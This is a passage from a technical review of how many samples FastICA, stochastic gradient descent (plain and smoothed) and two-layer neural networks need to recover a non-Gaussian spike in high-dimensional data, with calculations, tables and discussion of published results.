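With α = 1/√d, the condition is n > d³. Above that size the gains compound, because a larger α makes the next signal larger by the third power. For d = 100, the signal part develops as follows, once we include the rescaling that keeps the overlap below 1:

| Samples per batch | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^2.8 (400,000) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
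| d^3.2 (2.5 million) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| d⁴ (100 million) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the actual overlap would stay around 0.1 by chance. In the middle row, the three batches total 7.5 million samples, far fewer than the 100 million needed for a single large step. The overlap of 0.16 after one step matches the theorem's upper bound, which at d^3.2 samples is of order d^(−0.4), or 0.16. The calculation is compatible with the theorem because the theorem limits what one step can achieve, and a small gain in the first step can be enough for later steps to improve on.

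### Why the simulation fluctuates

Recovery at n = d^3.2 was slow and irregular in the simulation because of the constants. For the exponential contrast and β = 15, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.35 times the value in the simple formula. At d = 50 and n = d^3.2, the signal part of the overlap therefore falls from 0.14 to 0.07 in the first step, and growth requires an overlap of at least 0.20.

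Sampling noise adds a random amount of about 0.14 to this, so some runs cross 0.20 by luck. By this calculation, about 22% of runs cross in the first step, compared with roughly half at d^3.5 and 83% at d^3.8. Runs that cross recover the spike soon afterwards, while the others need a luckier batch. This fits the large fluctuations that Ricci and colleagues observed at all three sizes. At n = d⁴, the calculation gives overlaps of about 0.33 after one step and 0.98 after two, in line with the fast recovery they saw.

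A simulation at one dimension says little about the exponent, because a constant multiple of d³ can look like a higher power. With the factor 0.35, growth from a typical start requires about 8d³ samples. At d = 50 this is about one million, or about d^3.5. A clearer test would measure how the required n changes as d increases.

Ricci and colleagues also ran FastICA the way users normally do, with the same training set at every step, and report that the overall result does not change. For the values they used, d = 25 and β = 5, the same calculation puts the start of growth at about 13d³, which equals d^3.8 at this d. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer d⁴ over d³.

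### Theorems for a closely related algorithm

Rigorous results on tensor PCA support the d³ estimate. The comparable algorithm is power iteration, which multiplies the noisy fourth-order tensor by three copies of w and rescales the result. The kurtosis version of FastICA does the same with the sample cumulant tensor. If we treat n averaged observations as n samples, the tensor PCA results translate directly into sample sizes in powers of d.

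The sample requirement for tensor PCA has a history parallel to that of FastICA. *A statistical model for tensor PCA* (Richard and Montanari, 2014) proved that power iteration from a random start works with order d⁴ observations, and argued heuristically that the true requirement is d³. *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) largely confirmed the lower figure. It proved that the iteration converges within a bounded number of steps if α²√(n/d) exceeds a small power of d at the start. If this quantity is smaller than 1 by such a factor, the output behaves like a random vector. This is the growth condition from the heuristic calculation.

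Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, analyzed the iteration over a number of steps that can grow as a power of d. With that many steps, slightly fewer than d³ observations suffice (fewer by a power of log d), because random fluctuations eventually produce a lucky step. Their proof is also relevant to reusing data, because it shows that the overlap evolves almost as if each step had fresh, independent noise, even though the algorithm uses the same noise tensor throughout.

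None of these theorems applies directly to FastICA, because the noise in ICA is dependent across tensor entries. But the same scaling, a similar algorithm and the d^3.2 simulation all suggest that FastICA needs about d³ samples. If so, Ricci and colleagues' conclusion that stochastic gradient descent needs a lower power of d than FastICA holds for a single large step but probably not for repeated ones.

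Wu and Zhou also suggest a way to tell, without knowing v, whether a run has succeeded. During the search phase, consecutive estimates point in nearly unrelated directions. Once two consecutive estimates have an overlap of at least 1/2, the algorithm is most likely converging to the spike, and a few more steps complete the recovery.

All these estimates concern a single hidden direction, while users usually want several. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, 2026) analyses an online algorithm that learns several directions at once and keeps them orthogonal. If the estimates start near different sources, they evolve almost independently. If two start near the same source, the orthogonality constraint forces one away from it, which delays convergence. Random starts may therefore require more samples when there are several sources, although this analysis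 does not cover the FastICA update.

### Starting closer to the spike

Under the condition n > d/α⁴, starting with an overlap of d^(−1/4) reduces the number of samples needed from d³ to d², and starting with an overlap that does not shrink with d reduces it to order d, provided the start is independent of the samples used afterwards.

Such a start is hard to find. Users often run FastICA from many random directions and keep the best result. Auddy and Yuan show that this stops working in high dimension, because the number of random starts needed for a fixed overlap grows exponentially with d. Even the smaller overlap of d^(−1/4) soon becomes unrealistic. At d = 100, about one random direction in 800 reaches the required overlap of 0.32. At d = 4,096, the required overlap falls to 0.125, but only about one direction in 10¹⁵ reaches it.

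A spectral method can compute a starting point with a fixed overlap from order d² samples, and FastICA then only has to refine it. FastICA's poor sample complexity therefore comes from its random start. Prior knowledge can also supply a starting point. Huang and colleagues give the example of topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics. A document that is mostly about one topic already points roughly in that topic's direction.

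### Reducing the dimension first

Many users apply PCA before ICA and keep only the r leading components. FastICA then works in r dimensions, so the number of samples it needs depends on r. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 50 lowers d³ from 69 billion to 125,000, and d⁴ from nearly 300 trillion to about 6 million.

These savings are available only if the spike lies in the subspace that PCA keeps. *Reduce and Conquer*, by Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, studies a model in which it does, and proves that FastICA then recovers the most non-Gaussian direction from a number of samples proportional to the original dimension d. In this model r stays fixed as d grows, so the search for non-Gaussianity no longer gets harder.

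When the spike has the same variance as every other direction, the r components that PCA returns are essentially random and contain only a fraction r/d of the spike's squared length. This multiplies the excess kurtosis by (r/d)², which is about 1/6,700 for d = 4,096 and r = 50. By the growth calculation, FastICA would need about d⁴/r samples, 82 times as many as without the reduction. Even then, it would find only the part of the spike inside the subspace, which has an overlap of about 0.11 with v.

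The amount of reduction matters too. *Reduce and Conquer* mentions r = d/4 as a common choice. This lowers d³ by a factor of 64 and d⁴ by a factor of 256, but the exponents stay the same.

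## How many samples does stochastic gradient descent need?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, needs about d³ samples to find the spike from a random start. It uses nearly all of them in the search phase, while the overlap α stays close to 1/√d. It needs about d² samples if it averages the loss over directions far from its current estimate and uses the right contrast function.

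### One sample per step

Online SGD draws a fresh sample x at every step, moves w a little along the gradient for that sample, and rescales the result to length 1:

w̃ = w ± (δ/d) g

new w = w̃ / |w̃|

Here g is the gradient of G(w·x) with respect to w, without its component along w, and δ is the step size. The algorithm uses each sample once, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. The sign in front of δ depends on the contrast and on the sign of the kurtosis. With the wrong sign, the average step pulls α back towards zero and the search never ends.

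### The loss as a power series in the overlap

The population loss is the average of G(w·x) over the spiked data. Ricci and colleagues turn it into an average over pure Gaussian noise, which is easier to compute. Spiked data and noise differ only along v, so the likelihood ratio of one sample is a function ℓ(v·x) of its projection on the spike. Weighting each noise sample by this ratio gives

average of G(w·x) over spiked data = average of G(w·x) ℓ(v·x) over pure noise

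Both factors have expansions in Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of G are c_k = E[G(g)h_k(g)] with g standard Gaussian. The coefficients of ℓ are the Hermite averages E[h_k(s)] along the spike, the same ones that determine the low-degree threshold. Under pure noise, the average of h_j(w·x)h_k(v·x) is zero when j and k differ, and k! αᵏ when they are equal. Only matching terms survive:

L(α) = Σₖ c_k E[h_k(s)] αᵏ / k!

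Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent k*, the order of the first non-zero term after the constant. In the spiked cumulant model, whitening and the fair coin make the first three Hermite averages zero, which leaves

L(α) = c₀ + c₄ κ4(s) α⁴/24 + higher powers of α

so k* = 4. For the kurtosis contrast c₄ is 24, and the formula returns the α⁴κ4(s) of the earlier scaling rule. For the exponential contrast c₄ is about −0.53. At β = 10 and d = 100, the loss at a random start then differs from its value at α = 0 by less than 0.000004.

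No choice of the contrast function G can lower the exponent below 4, because the Hermite averages of the data do not depend on G. A bad choice can raise it, such as an even G when the latent variable is skewed.

### From α³ to d³

The slope of α⁴ is proportional to α³, so the average step changes the overlap by

α → α + (δ/d) c α³, with c = |c₄κ4(s)|/6

If we treat the steps as continuous time, dα/dt is proportional to α³, so 1/α² falls at a constant rate. At d = 100, 1/α² starts at 100, reaches 25 when α = 0.2, and reaches 4 when α = 0.5. Getting to α = 0.2 therefore takes 78% of the time needed to reach α = 0.5, so a run looks stuck for most of its length and then succeeds rather suddenly.

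Solving the equation from α = 1/√d gives an escape time of about d²/(2cδ) steps. If δ could stay fixed as d grows, d² samples would be enough. Sampling noise prevents this:

1. The gradient for a single sample has d coordinates of ordinary size, so its length is about √d. A step moves w by about δ/√d, almost entirely in directions unrelated to v.
2. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks α by about δ²α/(2d), up to a constant that depends on the contrast.
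3. The average gain is cδα³/d. It exceeds the shrinkage only if δ is below about 2cα², which is 2c/d at the start.

The step size must therefore be of order 1/d, and the escape time becomes d³.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove both halves of this threshold for a general class of losses, and Ricci and colleagues apply the result to noisy ICA. If n exceeds d³(log d)² by a growing factor and δ is much larger than d/n but much smaller than √(d/n), then α tends to 1. If n grows more slowly than d³ and δ is at most of order √(d/n), even the largest overlap during the run tends to zero. For step sizes that are merely bounded, the proof rules out success only up to about d² samples. The shrinkage calculation suggests, but does not prove, that larger steps don't help.

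For other latent variables the same theorems give d^(k*−1) samples when k* is at least 3, and order d up to logarithms when k* is 2:

| Latent variable | k* | Plain online SGD | Low-degree threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, data not whitened | 2 | d, up to logarithms | d |
| Skewed, with a contrast that is not even | 3 | d² | d^1.5 |
| Coin flip, whitened | 4 | d³ | d² |
| 0 with probability 2/3, otherwise ±√3 | 6 | d⁵ | d³ |

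The cubic law for ICA predates the information exponent. Rattray (2002), in *Stochastic Trapping in a Solvable Model of On-Line Independent Component Analysis*, found that noise stabilises a useless solution near the start. Escaping it took a learning rate of order 1/d² (the δ/d of the update above) and typically about d³ iterations. Rattray and Basalyga, in *Scaling laws and local minima in Hebbian ICA*, reported the same kind of trapping for batch learning. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) proved a cubic requirement for a classification task whose signal first appears in the fourth-order cumulants, and *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found a d³ requirement for a simple denoiser.

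### How large the constant is

A signal-to-noise ratio makes the calculation more precise. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, define it as

SNR = (average of g·v)² / average of |g|²

With the best step size, α grows by SNR/(2α) per sample. Stochastic gradient descent therefore needs as many samples as it takes for α to grow from 1/√d to order 1 at this rate.

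With the fourth Hermite polynomial h₄(s) = s⁴ − 6s² + 3 as the contrast, the ratio is κ4(s)²α⁶/(6d), and the search takes about 3d³/κ4(s)² samples, or 1.1 million for d = 100 and β = 10. The exponential contrast extracts less signal per sample and needs about four times as many samples.

This agrees with the simulations of Ricci and colleagues, who ran plain SGD with the exponential contrast at d = 40 and β = 15 for 5d³ samples. The estimate for these values is about 4d³ samples. SGD failed to recover the spike in the linear and quadratic regimes, but recovered it in the cubic regime.

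FastICA probably needs about the same power of d when it takes several steps.

### Averaging over distant directions

The signal at a random start is weak because the loss is almost flat there. One remedy is to evaluate the loss elsewhere, as Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) proposed for tensor PCA in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*. Their algorithm computes the gradient at many random positions and follows the average. The noise in the landscape is largely uncorrelated between distant positions, so averaging cancels much of it, while the signal's contributions add up.

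For tensors of even order, such as the fourth-order cumulant tensor, both v and −v are solutions. Gradients at different positions point towards one or the other, so averaging them cancels the signal along with the noise. Biroli and colleagues therefore begin by averaging the matrix of second derivatives, which is the same for v and −v, over the random positions. They move along the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue for a few steps, then switch to gradients once the estimate favours one of the two solutions. In their analysis and simulations, the method matches the best efficient algorithms known for tensor PCA.

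Damian and colleagues built the averaging into the loss. For a number λ that sets how far the average reaches, they replace G(w·x) by its average over the directions

(w + λz)/√(1 + λ²)

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. With λ = d^(1/4), which is 3.16 at d = 100, these directions are about 72 degrees away from w.

To see what this does to the signal, take a loss proportional to α⁴. The overlap of a shifted direction with v is (α + λ z·v)/√(1 + λ²), and z·v is random with variance about 1/d. The average of its fourth power is

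(α⁴ + 6α²λ²/d + 3λ⁴/d²) / (1 + λ²)²

The middle term is new and grows with α² instead of α⁴, so the landscape is less flat around α = 0. At d = 100, α = 0.1 and λ² = 10, the slope of the new term is 30 times that of the old one. The denominator makes both terms smaller, so smoothing helps only if the noise shrinks even more.

### The signal-to-noise calculation for ICA

Damian and colleagues analysed supervised learning, where the data contain labels. Ricci and colleagues adapted the calculation to ICA, which requires keeping two exponents apart. The information exponent of the loss is 4. The contrast function has an exponent of its own, k₂, the order of its first non-zero Hermite coefficient c_k after the constant. Ignoring constants, the calculation runs as follows:

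1. The smoothed signal along v is α/(λ²d), as long as α is below λ/√d. This is the slope of the new term above.
2. The noise depends on how strongly the gradients at two of the averaged directions agree. Two such directions have an overlap of about 1/λ² with each other.
3. If the contrast's first Hermite term has order k₂, its derivative starts at order k₂ − 1, and the agreement between the two gradients is the overlap to that power, (1/λ²)^(k₂−1).
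4. Smoothing contributes another factor 1/λ² to the squared gradient, and there are d coordinates. The squared noise is therefore d/λ^(2k₂).

Dividing the squared signal by the squared noise gives

SNR = α² λ^(2(k₂−2)) / d³

The largest useful λ is d^(1/4). Increasing λ further does not reduce the noise, because different z have chance overlaps of order 1/√d.

With k₂ = 4 and λ = d^(1/4), the ratio is α²/d². The overlap then grows exponentially, at a rate of about 1/d² per sample, and reaches a useful size after d² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. With k₂ = 2, λ drops out of the formula because the noise shrinks exactly as fast as the signal, so the requirement stays at d³ for any λ.

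Ricci and colleagues prove this rigorously for smoothed SGD. For any λ between 1 and d^(1/4), on the order of d³/λ^(2(k₂−2)) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the overlap to at least 1 − d^(−1/4). Their theorem assumes an even contrast, a bounded likelihood ratio, a loss that increases steadily with α, and a starting overlap of at least order 1/√d.

In the simulation, smoothed SGD recovered the spike in the quadratic regime, while plain SGD did not. The smoothed run used h₄ as its contrast and the plain run used the exponential. This difference probably doesn't affect the comparison in that regime, because plain SGD should fail at d² samples with either contrast.

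### Which contrast functions benefit

Smoothing does not lower the exponent of d in the sample complexity for the exponential and log cosh contrasts, because both have k₂ = 2. With the fourth Hermite polynomial, which has k₂ = 4, smoothed SGD needs on the order of d² samples.

Ricci and colleagues remark that on whitened data h₄ is nothing but the excess kurtosis s⁴ − 3. This is true of averages but not of single samples. The two functions are related by

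s⁴ − 3 = h₄(s) + 6(s² − 1)

The average of (w·x)² − 1 over whitened data is zero for every w, so both contrasts have the same population loss. For a single sample, this extra term is not zero, and it adds noise but no signal. It also gives s⁴ − 3 an exponent of k₂ = 2. Smoothed SGD on the ordinary fourth power should therefore still need about d³ samples.

The eigenvector method had the same problem. Suppose λ is large but well below √d. The part of the smoothed h₄ loss that carries the new signal is then, for one sample, approximately

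6(|x|² − d)(w·x)² / (λ²d)

Its average over the data is proportional to wᵀMw, where M is the matrix whose extreme eigenvector is the spike, so smoothed SGD searches for an eigenvector of M one sample at a time. If we replace h₄ with s⁴ − 3, we no longer subtract d, and we get the average of |x|²xxᵀ, whose sampling error also requires n above d³. Damian and colleagues note a more general connection between the two approaches, which is that smoothing becomes a known spectral method for tensor PCA in the limit of very large λ.

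For d = 100 and β = 10, smoothed SGD with h₄ should need roughly 25,000 samples once constants are included, compared with 1.1 million without smoothing. The eigenvector of M reaches an overlap of about 0.85 at 30,000 samples, so its sample requirement is comparable to that of smoothed SGD.

Choosing h₄ requires knowing that the fourth cumulant is the first informative one. Ricci and colleagues consider this tuning impossible in practice, though they add that kurtosis is the most classical measure in ICA. Standard training may also do some smoothing by itself. The noise in SGD keeps the weights moving around in a small region, so over longer times they follow an averaged gradient. Damian and colleagues conjecture that SGD on small batches can reach the lower exponent without explicit smoothing if the batch size and learning rate are well chosen.

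### What smoothing leaves in place

Ricci and colleagues close the gap between the d³ samples at which plain SGD works and the d² at which the best known efficient algorithms work. They describe this as closing the statistical-to-computational gap of SGD, although the gap between d and d² remains.

We should not expect smoothing to reduce the number of samples further, because it only helps SGD use the same fourth-order signal as M. The low-degree and statistical-query bounds put the limit for such methods at d² samples. SGD also cannot imitate exhaustive search, because it takes only one step per sample and so visits a tiny fraction of the candidate directions.

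### After the search phase

Once α is no longer small, SGD becomes efficient. Ben Arous and colleagues find that it takes only order d samples to go from a fixed small overlap to one near 1, whatever the information exponent is. This seems to require a larger step size than the search did, because the equation for the average step would give order d² samples if δ stayed at 1/d. Damian and colleagues do change the step size. After the search phase, they switch off smoothing and use a learning rate that starts at about 1/d and then decays. In either case, the number of samples used in the second phase is negligible compared with d³.

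Wang and Lu (2017), in *The Scaling Limit of High-Dimensional Online Independent Component Analysis*, derived an exact description of this phase. They keep δ fixed, let d grow, and measure time t in units of d samples. The random path of the overlap then becomes a deterministic curve. For a symmetric source with negative excess kurtosis and a fourth-power contrast, the squared overlap q = α² obeys

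dq/dt = 2δ|κ4|q²(1 − q) − δ²q[15 − 15|κ4|q²(1 − q) + (m₆ − 15)q³]

where κ4 is the excess kurtosis of the projection on the spike and m₆ is its sixth moment. The first term is the pull of the signal, and the second is the shrinkage caused by noise. In simulations with d = 5,000, averages over ten runs followed the predicted curves closely.

Near q = 0, the signal term is proportional to q² and the noise term to q, so the noise term dominates. Zero overlap is therefore a stable state for every fixed step size. If δ is small enough, there is a second stable state with a large overlap, and a threshold separates the two. The algorithm succeeds if its initial overlap is above this threshold, but the overlap decays to zero if it starts below.

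For small δ, this threshold is q ≈ 7.5δ/|κ4|. A random start has q = 1/d, so it lies above the threshold only if δ is below 2|κ4|/(15d). For d = 5,000 and a pure coin flip, the step size must be below about 0.00005, but Wang and Lu plot the equation for step sizes between 0.02 and 0.08. With a step size of order 1/d, the equation gives an escape time of order d² in units of d samples, which is again order d³ samples.

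### The step size and the moments of the source

Gültekin, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Learning Rate Should Scale Inversely with High-Order Data Moments*, used this equation to study how the source affects the choice of step size. Their source is a weighted sum of a coin flip and a uniform variable, and changing the weight changes its fourth and sixth moments. Converted from squared overlaps, their thresholds for the starting overlap are:

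| Source | Excess kurtosis | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.03 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −2 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Sum, with weight 0.6 on the coin flip | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | no start succeeds |

For the sources that Gültekin and colleagues use, fragile learning is more accurately attributed to weak non-Gaussianity. They attribute it to strong non-Gaussianity, in the form of high moments, but a Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3 and all their sources are below that, so a higher fourth moment means a source closer to Gaussian. The third row of the table has the highest moments and needs the smallest steps and the best start because its signal is the weakest.

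A heavy-tailed source would behave differently, because its larger kurtosis strengthens the pull of the signal at small overlaps, while its larger sixth moment adds noise mainly when q is close to 1. Stochastic gradient descent could find such a source easily and still need small steps to estimate it accurately.

### Several sources at once

The limiting equations of Genç for learning several directions at once track the overlap of every estimate with every source. They predict which source an estimate will find. With a fourth-power contrast and two sources, the boundary is where

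|κ4| α² is the same for both sources

This follows from the α³ law. An overlap's growth relative to its size is proportional to |κ4|α². The source with the larger value pulls ahead, and its lead increases. An estimate therefore moves toward a source with an excess kurtosis of −2 even if it starts somewhat closer to one with −0.75. The two sources are roughly in balance when the starting overlaps are 0.18 and 0.30, respectively.

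If two estimates start on the same side of this boundary, the constraint that keeps them orthogonal makes one of them turn back. In one of Genç's simulations, that estimate gained overlap with the second source, lost it, and then recovered the first source.

The step size also determines how many sources the algorithm can find. Each source has its own largest workable step size, which depends on its fourth and sixth moments. When Genç raised the step size δ in an experiment with ten sources, the number of recovered sources fell in discrete steps. With competing starts, the number fell in the same way, but at smaller step sizes. A test with spectra from satellite-style remote sensing images also agreed with the equations, although only the directions came from real data and the sources were artificial.

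These trajectories start at overlaps of about 0.3, so they leave out the search phase. Basalyga and Rattray (2003), in *Statistical Dynamics of On-line Independent Component Analysis*, studied a related algorithm nearer to its random start. They found that the algorithm passes through a series of unstable fixed points and that random fluctuations govern how it leaves each one. A run with several sources may therefore have several slow phases.

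### Why labels make the problem easier

The information exponent comes from supervised learning, where it has proved less of an obstacle than it first seemed. In a single-index model, the inputs x are Gaussian noise, and each label y = σ(v·x) depends on one hidden direction v. If σ is the fourth Hermite polynomial, the information exponent is 4, and plain online SGD needs about d³ samples.

Squaring the labels changes this completely. The average of h₄(g)²h₂(g) over a standard Gaussian is 192, so the squared labels have an information exponent of 2:

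average of y²(xxᵀ − I) = 192 vvᵀ

The spike is now the leading eigenvector of a matrix that we can estimate well from about d samples, up to logarithms.

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, describe how this idea led to a better measure of difficulty, the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is typically 1 when σ has no symmetry and 2 when σ is even, and in both cases efficient algorithms need only order d samples. Larger values occur mostly for carefully constructed functions, and small changes to such a function usually remove the difficulty. Parity functions are the main exception.

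SGD can produce such a transformation even when the algorithm doesn't explicitly include one. Defilippis and colleagues list reusing data and changing the loss function among the ways to avoid the limit set by the information exponent. Reusing data works because the first step on a sample adds a multiple of its label to w·x, so the second gradient on that sample contains a non-linear function of the label.

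ICA has no labels to transform. In the formula for the population loss, the likelihood ratio ℓ(v·x) takes the place of the label, and its first non-constant term has order 4. Squaring the ratio would help in the same way, but a supervised learner is given the label with every sample, while computing the ratio for even one sample requires knowing v.

Taking two steps in a row on the same sample doesn't seem to help either. After the first step, the projection of x on the new w is

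w·x ± (δ/d)|x|²G′(w·x)

up to a small correction. The only new quantity in the second gradient is |x|². It does carry information about the spike, but it varies by only about √(2/d) relative to its mean, and the original noise is still there. The signal-to-noise calculation gives about d³ samples again. Over many passes through a fixed data set the answer is less clear, since the theorems on plain SGD for ICA assume fresh samples. Damian and colleagues argue that smoothing also works on a fixed data set, with about d² samples when the information exponent is 4.

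The closest equivalent of a label transformation is to weight each sample by |x|² − d. SGD on the loss (|x|² − d)(w·x)² has a signal proportional to α from the start, and by the same calculation it needs d² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Reusing or reweighting the data in another way would not be enough to get below d², because the low-degree bounds already allow a polynomial to use every sample as often as its degree permits.

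## Do neural networks learn such features with fewer samples than fixed-feature methods?

In the experiments so far, neural networks learn with far fewer samples than fixed-feature methods. Two-layer networks learn to distinguish the spiked cumulant model from pure noise with order d² samples. Random features, the standard fixed-feature method, do no better than chance with the same data, and theory suggests that they would need about d⁴ samples. It is less clear why the networks need so few samples, because the theory for a single neuron predicts about d³.

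### Fixed and learned features

A two-layer network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x)

Each hidden unit projects the input onto its own direction w_k and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). Training normally adjusts both the directions w_k and the output weights a_k. If training succeeds, some of the directions turn towards the spike v.

A random feature model uses the same formula, but it draws the directions at random and never changes them. It fits only the output weights, usually by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This problem has a direct solution, so there is no search phase. But the directions never get closer to v. As the number of random features grows, the model approaches a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between pairs of inputs.

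A network with a trainable first layer can behave in much the same way. Suppose the network is very wide and its output carries a factor of 1/√m. Each weight then has to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by an ordinary amount. If θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their initial values, the output stays close to

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

In the lazy regime, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a fixed list of features, and training only fits a linear model to them. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that individual weights converge to their initial values as the width increases, whereas other ways of scaling the network allow feature learning.

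A lazy network is more flexible than a random feature model of the same width. With 5d hidden units, the gradient with respect to the first layer gives the lazy network about 5d² features, while the random feature model has 5d. When d = 100, the lazy network has about 50,000 features and the random feature model has 500.

### The two classification tasks

Székely and colleagues compared two-layer networks against random-feature models, each with 5d hidden units. The task was to classify single inputs as pure Gaussian noise or as spiked data, with n training samples from each class. In one version the spiked data came from the spiked Wishart model with β = 5, and in the other from the spiked cumulant model with β = 10 and a coin-flip latent variable.

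They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, making 50 passes through the data on the Wishart task and 200 on the cumulant task. They used early stopping, which keeps the best version of the network from before it starts to overfit, and averaged the results over ten runs.

The two classes overlap, so even a classifier given the exact v would misclassify many samples. Direct calculation gives a best possible accuracy of about 70% on the Wishart task and 71% on the cumulant task. Any fixed accuracy above 50% is still enough for detection, because a test can combine the classifier's outputs on many samples.

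On the Wishart task, the networks succeeded with order d samples. The highest overlap between a hidden unit and the spike rose from chance level to a large value, and this transition became clearer as d increased. With order d² samples, the networks recovered the spike almost perfectly. Random features approached chance level when the number of samples grew only in proportion to d. With order d² samples, they learned the task, but less well than the networks.

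On the cumulant task, neither the neural networks nor the random features beat chance with order d samples. With order d² samples, the networks solved the task, but the random features were still at chance.

| Task | First useful order | Networks succeed at | Random features | Kernel theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked Wishart | 2 | order d | succeed at order d² | d² |
| Spiked cumulant | 4 | order d² | at chance at order d² | d⁴ |

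The highest overlap with the spike is large even before training, so a high value alone does not show that a network has learned. At d = 100, the best of 500 random directions has an overlap of about 0.3. This is why the highest overlap was well above 1/√d on the cumulant task with order d samples. It stayed flat as n increased, so the networks had not learned the spike.

### Why random features fail

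Random features have no preferred direction, so to learn a function of v·x they must learn a general polynomial in all d coordinates. At d = 100, such a polynomial has 5,050 coefficients of degree two and about 4.4 million of degree four. A network that aligns a hidden unit with v has to learn only the 100 entries of v and a function of one variable.

According to *Random features and polynomial rules*, fixed-feature methods can learn features of order K from order dᴷ samples, so their test error falls in steps as the number of samples grows. On the Wishart task, the ideal score is quadratic in v·x, so K = 2 and the sample count is of order d². On the cumulant task, the first term that differs between the classes is the fourth Hermite polynomial h₄(v·x), so K = 4 and the count is of order d⁴, or 100 million samples at d = 100.

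Székely and colleagues say random features fail on the cumulant task because order d² samples limit them to a quadratic approximation of a fourth-order target. This is right for least squares, but a quadratic function can still classify inputs with about 67% accuracy if an input is labelled as spiked whenever (v·x)² exceeds 0.36. Least squares can't find this rule because whitening gives every quadratic function the same average in both classes, so the labels are uncorrelated with all quadratic functions.

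The number of random features also limits what the model can learn. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives the test error when the numbers of features and samples both grow as powers of d, for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. The model performs as well as a kernel method with infinitely many features when it has far more features than samples, but more data do not help once samples far outnumber features. A model with 5d random features can therefore learn little more than a linear function in high dimension, however many samples it gets. Solving the cumulant task with random features would thus require both more data and many more features.

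This makes the success of random features on the Wishart task surprising, since the target is quadratic and the model had only 5d features. Finite d may be part of the explanation. For instance, the spike raises the average of |x|² from d to d + β, and a sum of many random ReLU units can approximate the length of x. At d = 100 and β = 5, classifying by length alone gives about 56% accuracy, but this advantage disappears as d grows. The spike also makes the inputs non-isotropic, which the theorem of Hu and colleagues does not cover. Székely and colleagues accurately predicted the performance of random features with order d samples, but the approximation behind their prediction broke down at order d². The d² threshold for random features on this task is therefore better supported for models with at least order d² features than for the ones in the experiment.

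The comparison also favours the networks because they had more adjustable weights than random feature models of the same width, about 50,000 versus 500 at d = 100. Giving the random features the same number of weights should help on the Wishart task but not on the cumulant task, where order d² samples would still limit them to degree two. Székely and colleagues tested lazy training itself only on artificial images, where the laziest network also failed.

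### Do the labels make the task easier?

Independent component analysis has no labels, but we can turn it into the networks' labelled task because one of the two classes is pure Gaussian noise, which a computer can generate. Given unlabelled whitened data, we can generate the noise class, train a network to separate it from the data, and look for hidden units that have turned towards a common direction. This takes the same number of real samples as the labelled task.

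Transforming the labels, which makes many supervised problems much easier, doesn't help here either. Each label is either +1 or −1, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Squaring the label, for example, always gives 1.

Training the networks this way depends on specifying the alternative exactly. If the real data differed from the artificial noise in some way that was easier to detect, such as slightly imperfect whitening, a network could learn to separate the classes without finding v.

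### Why did the networks not need d³ samples?

*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) proves that the d³ threshold of online stochastic gradient descent also applies to a single neuron on this classification task, if the steps are small enough. On the Wishart task, the paper's threshold is d up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the network experiments. The disagreement therefore concerns only the cumulant spike, and it has several possible explanations.

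One is the large number of hidden units. At the best step size, a single neuron's search time is proportional to 1/α⁴, where α is its initial overlap. At d = 100, the best-aligned of 500 units starts with three times the typical overlap, which shortens its search by a factor of about 80. That is close to the factor of 100 between d³ and d² at this dimension, but the advantage grows only as (log d)² in the limit of large d.

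Székely and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiments with every hidden unit's initial overlap set to exactly 1/√d. The highest overlaps at small n fell, as expected, but the results were otherwise qualitatively the same. The journal version of their paper, *Learning from higher order statistics, efficiently* (2025), suggests that the many units without a large overlap may dominate the training of a wide network. So the lucky start is probably not the main explanation.

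Repeated use of the data is another possible explanation. At d = 100, 200 passes through d² samples process two million spiked inputs, which is twice d³. The number of distinct samples could then scale as d² while the number of inputs processed scales as d³. A simulation by Bardone and Goldt is consistent with this. They trained a network with 512 hidden units at d = 128, on data that also contained easier signals in other directions. The network took more than a million steps to start using an independent cumulant spike, while d² is about 16,000 and d³ is about 2.1 million. The number of steps also depends on the learning rate, so this is only weak evidence for a cubic law.

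Reusing data may not be enough, since power iteration in tensor PCA uses the same observations at every step and still needs nearly d³ of them. Bardone and Goldt list as an open question how reusing data affects learning from higher-order cumulants.

The loss function may also matter. Bardone and Goldt analyse a loss whose gradient for each sample depends on the label y and on w·x, but not on how well the network already predicts y. With squared error, the gradient also contains the factor y − f(x). If a wide network's output varies with the length of its input, this factor contains a multiple of |x|² − d, the weight that lets stochastic gradient descent succeed with about d² samples. By the same signal-to-noise calculation, a variation of ordinary size in f(x) would be enough. Nobody seems to have tested whether networks benefit from this in practice, and training may remove the variation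 before it has much effect.

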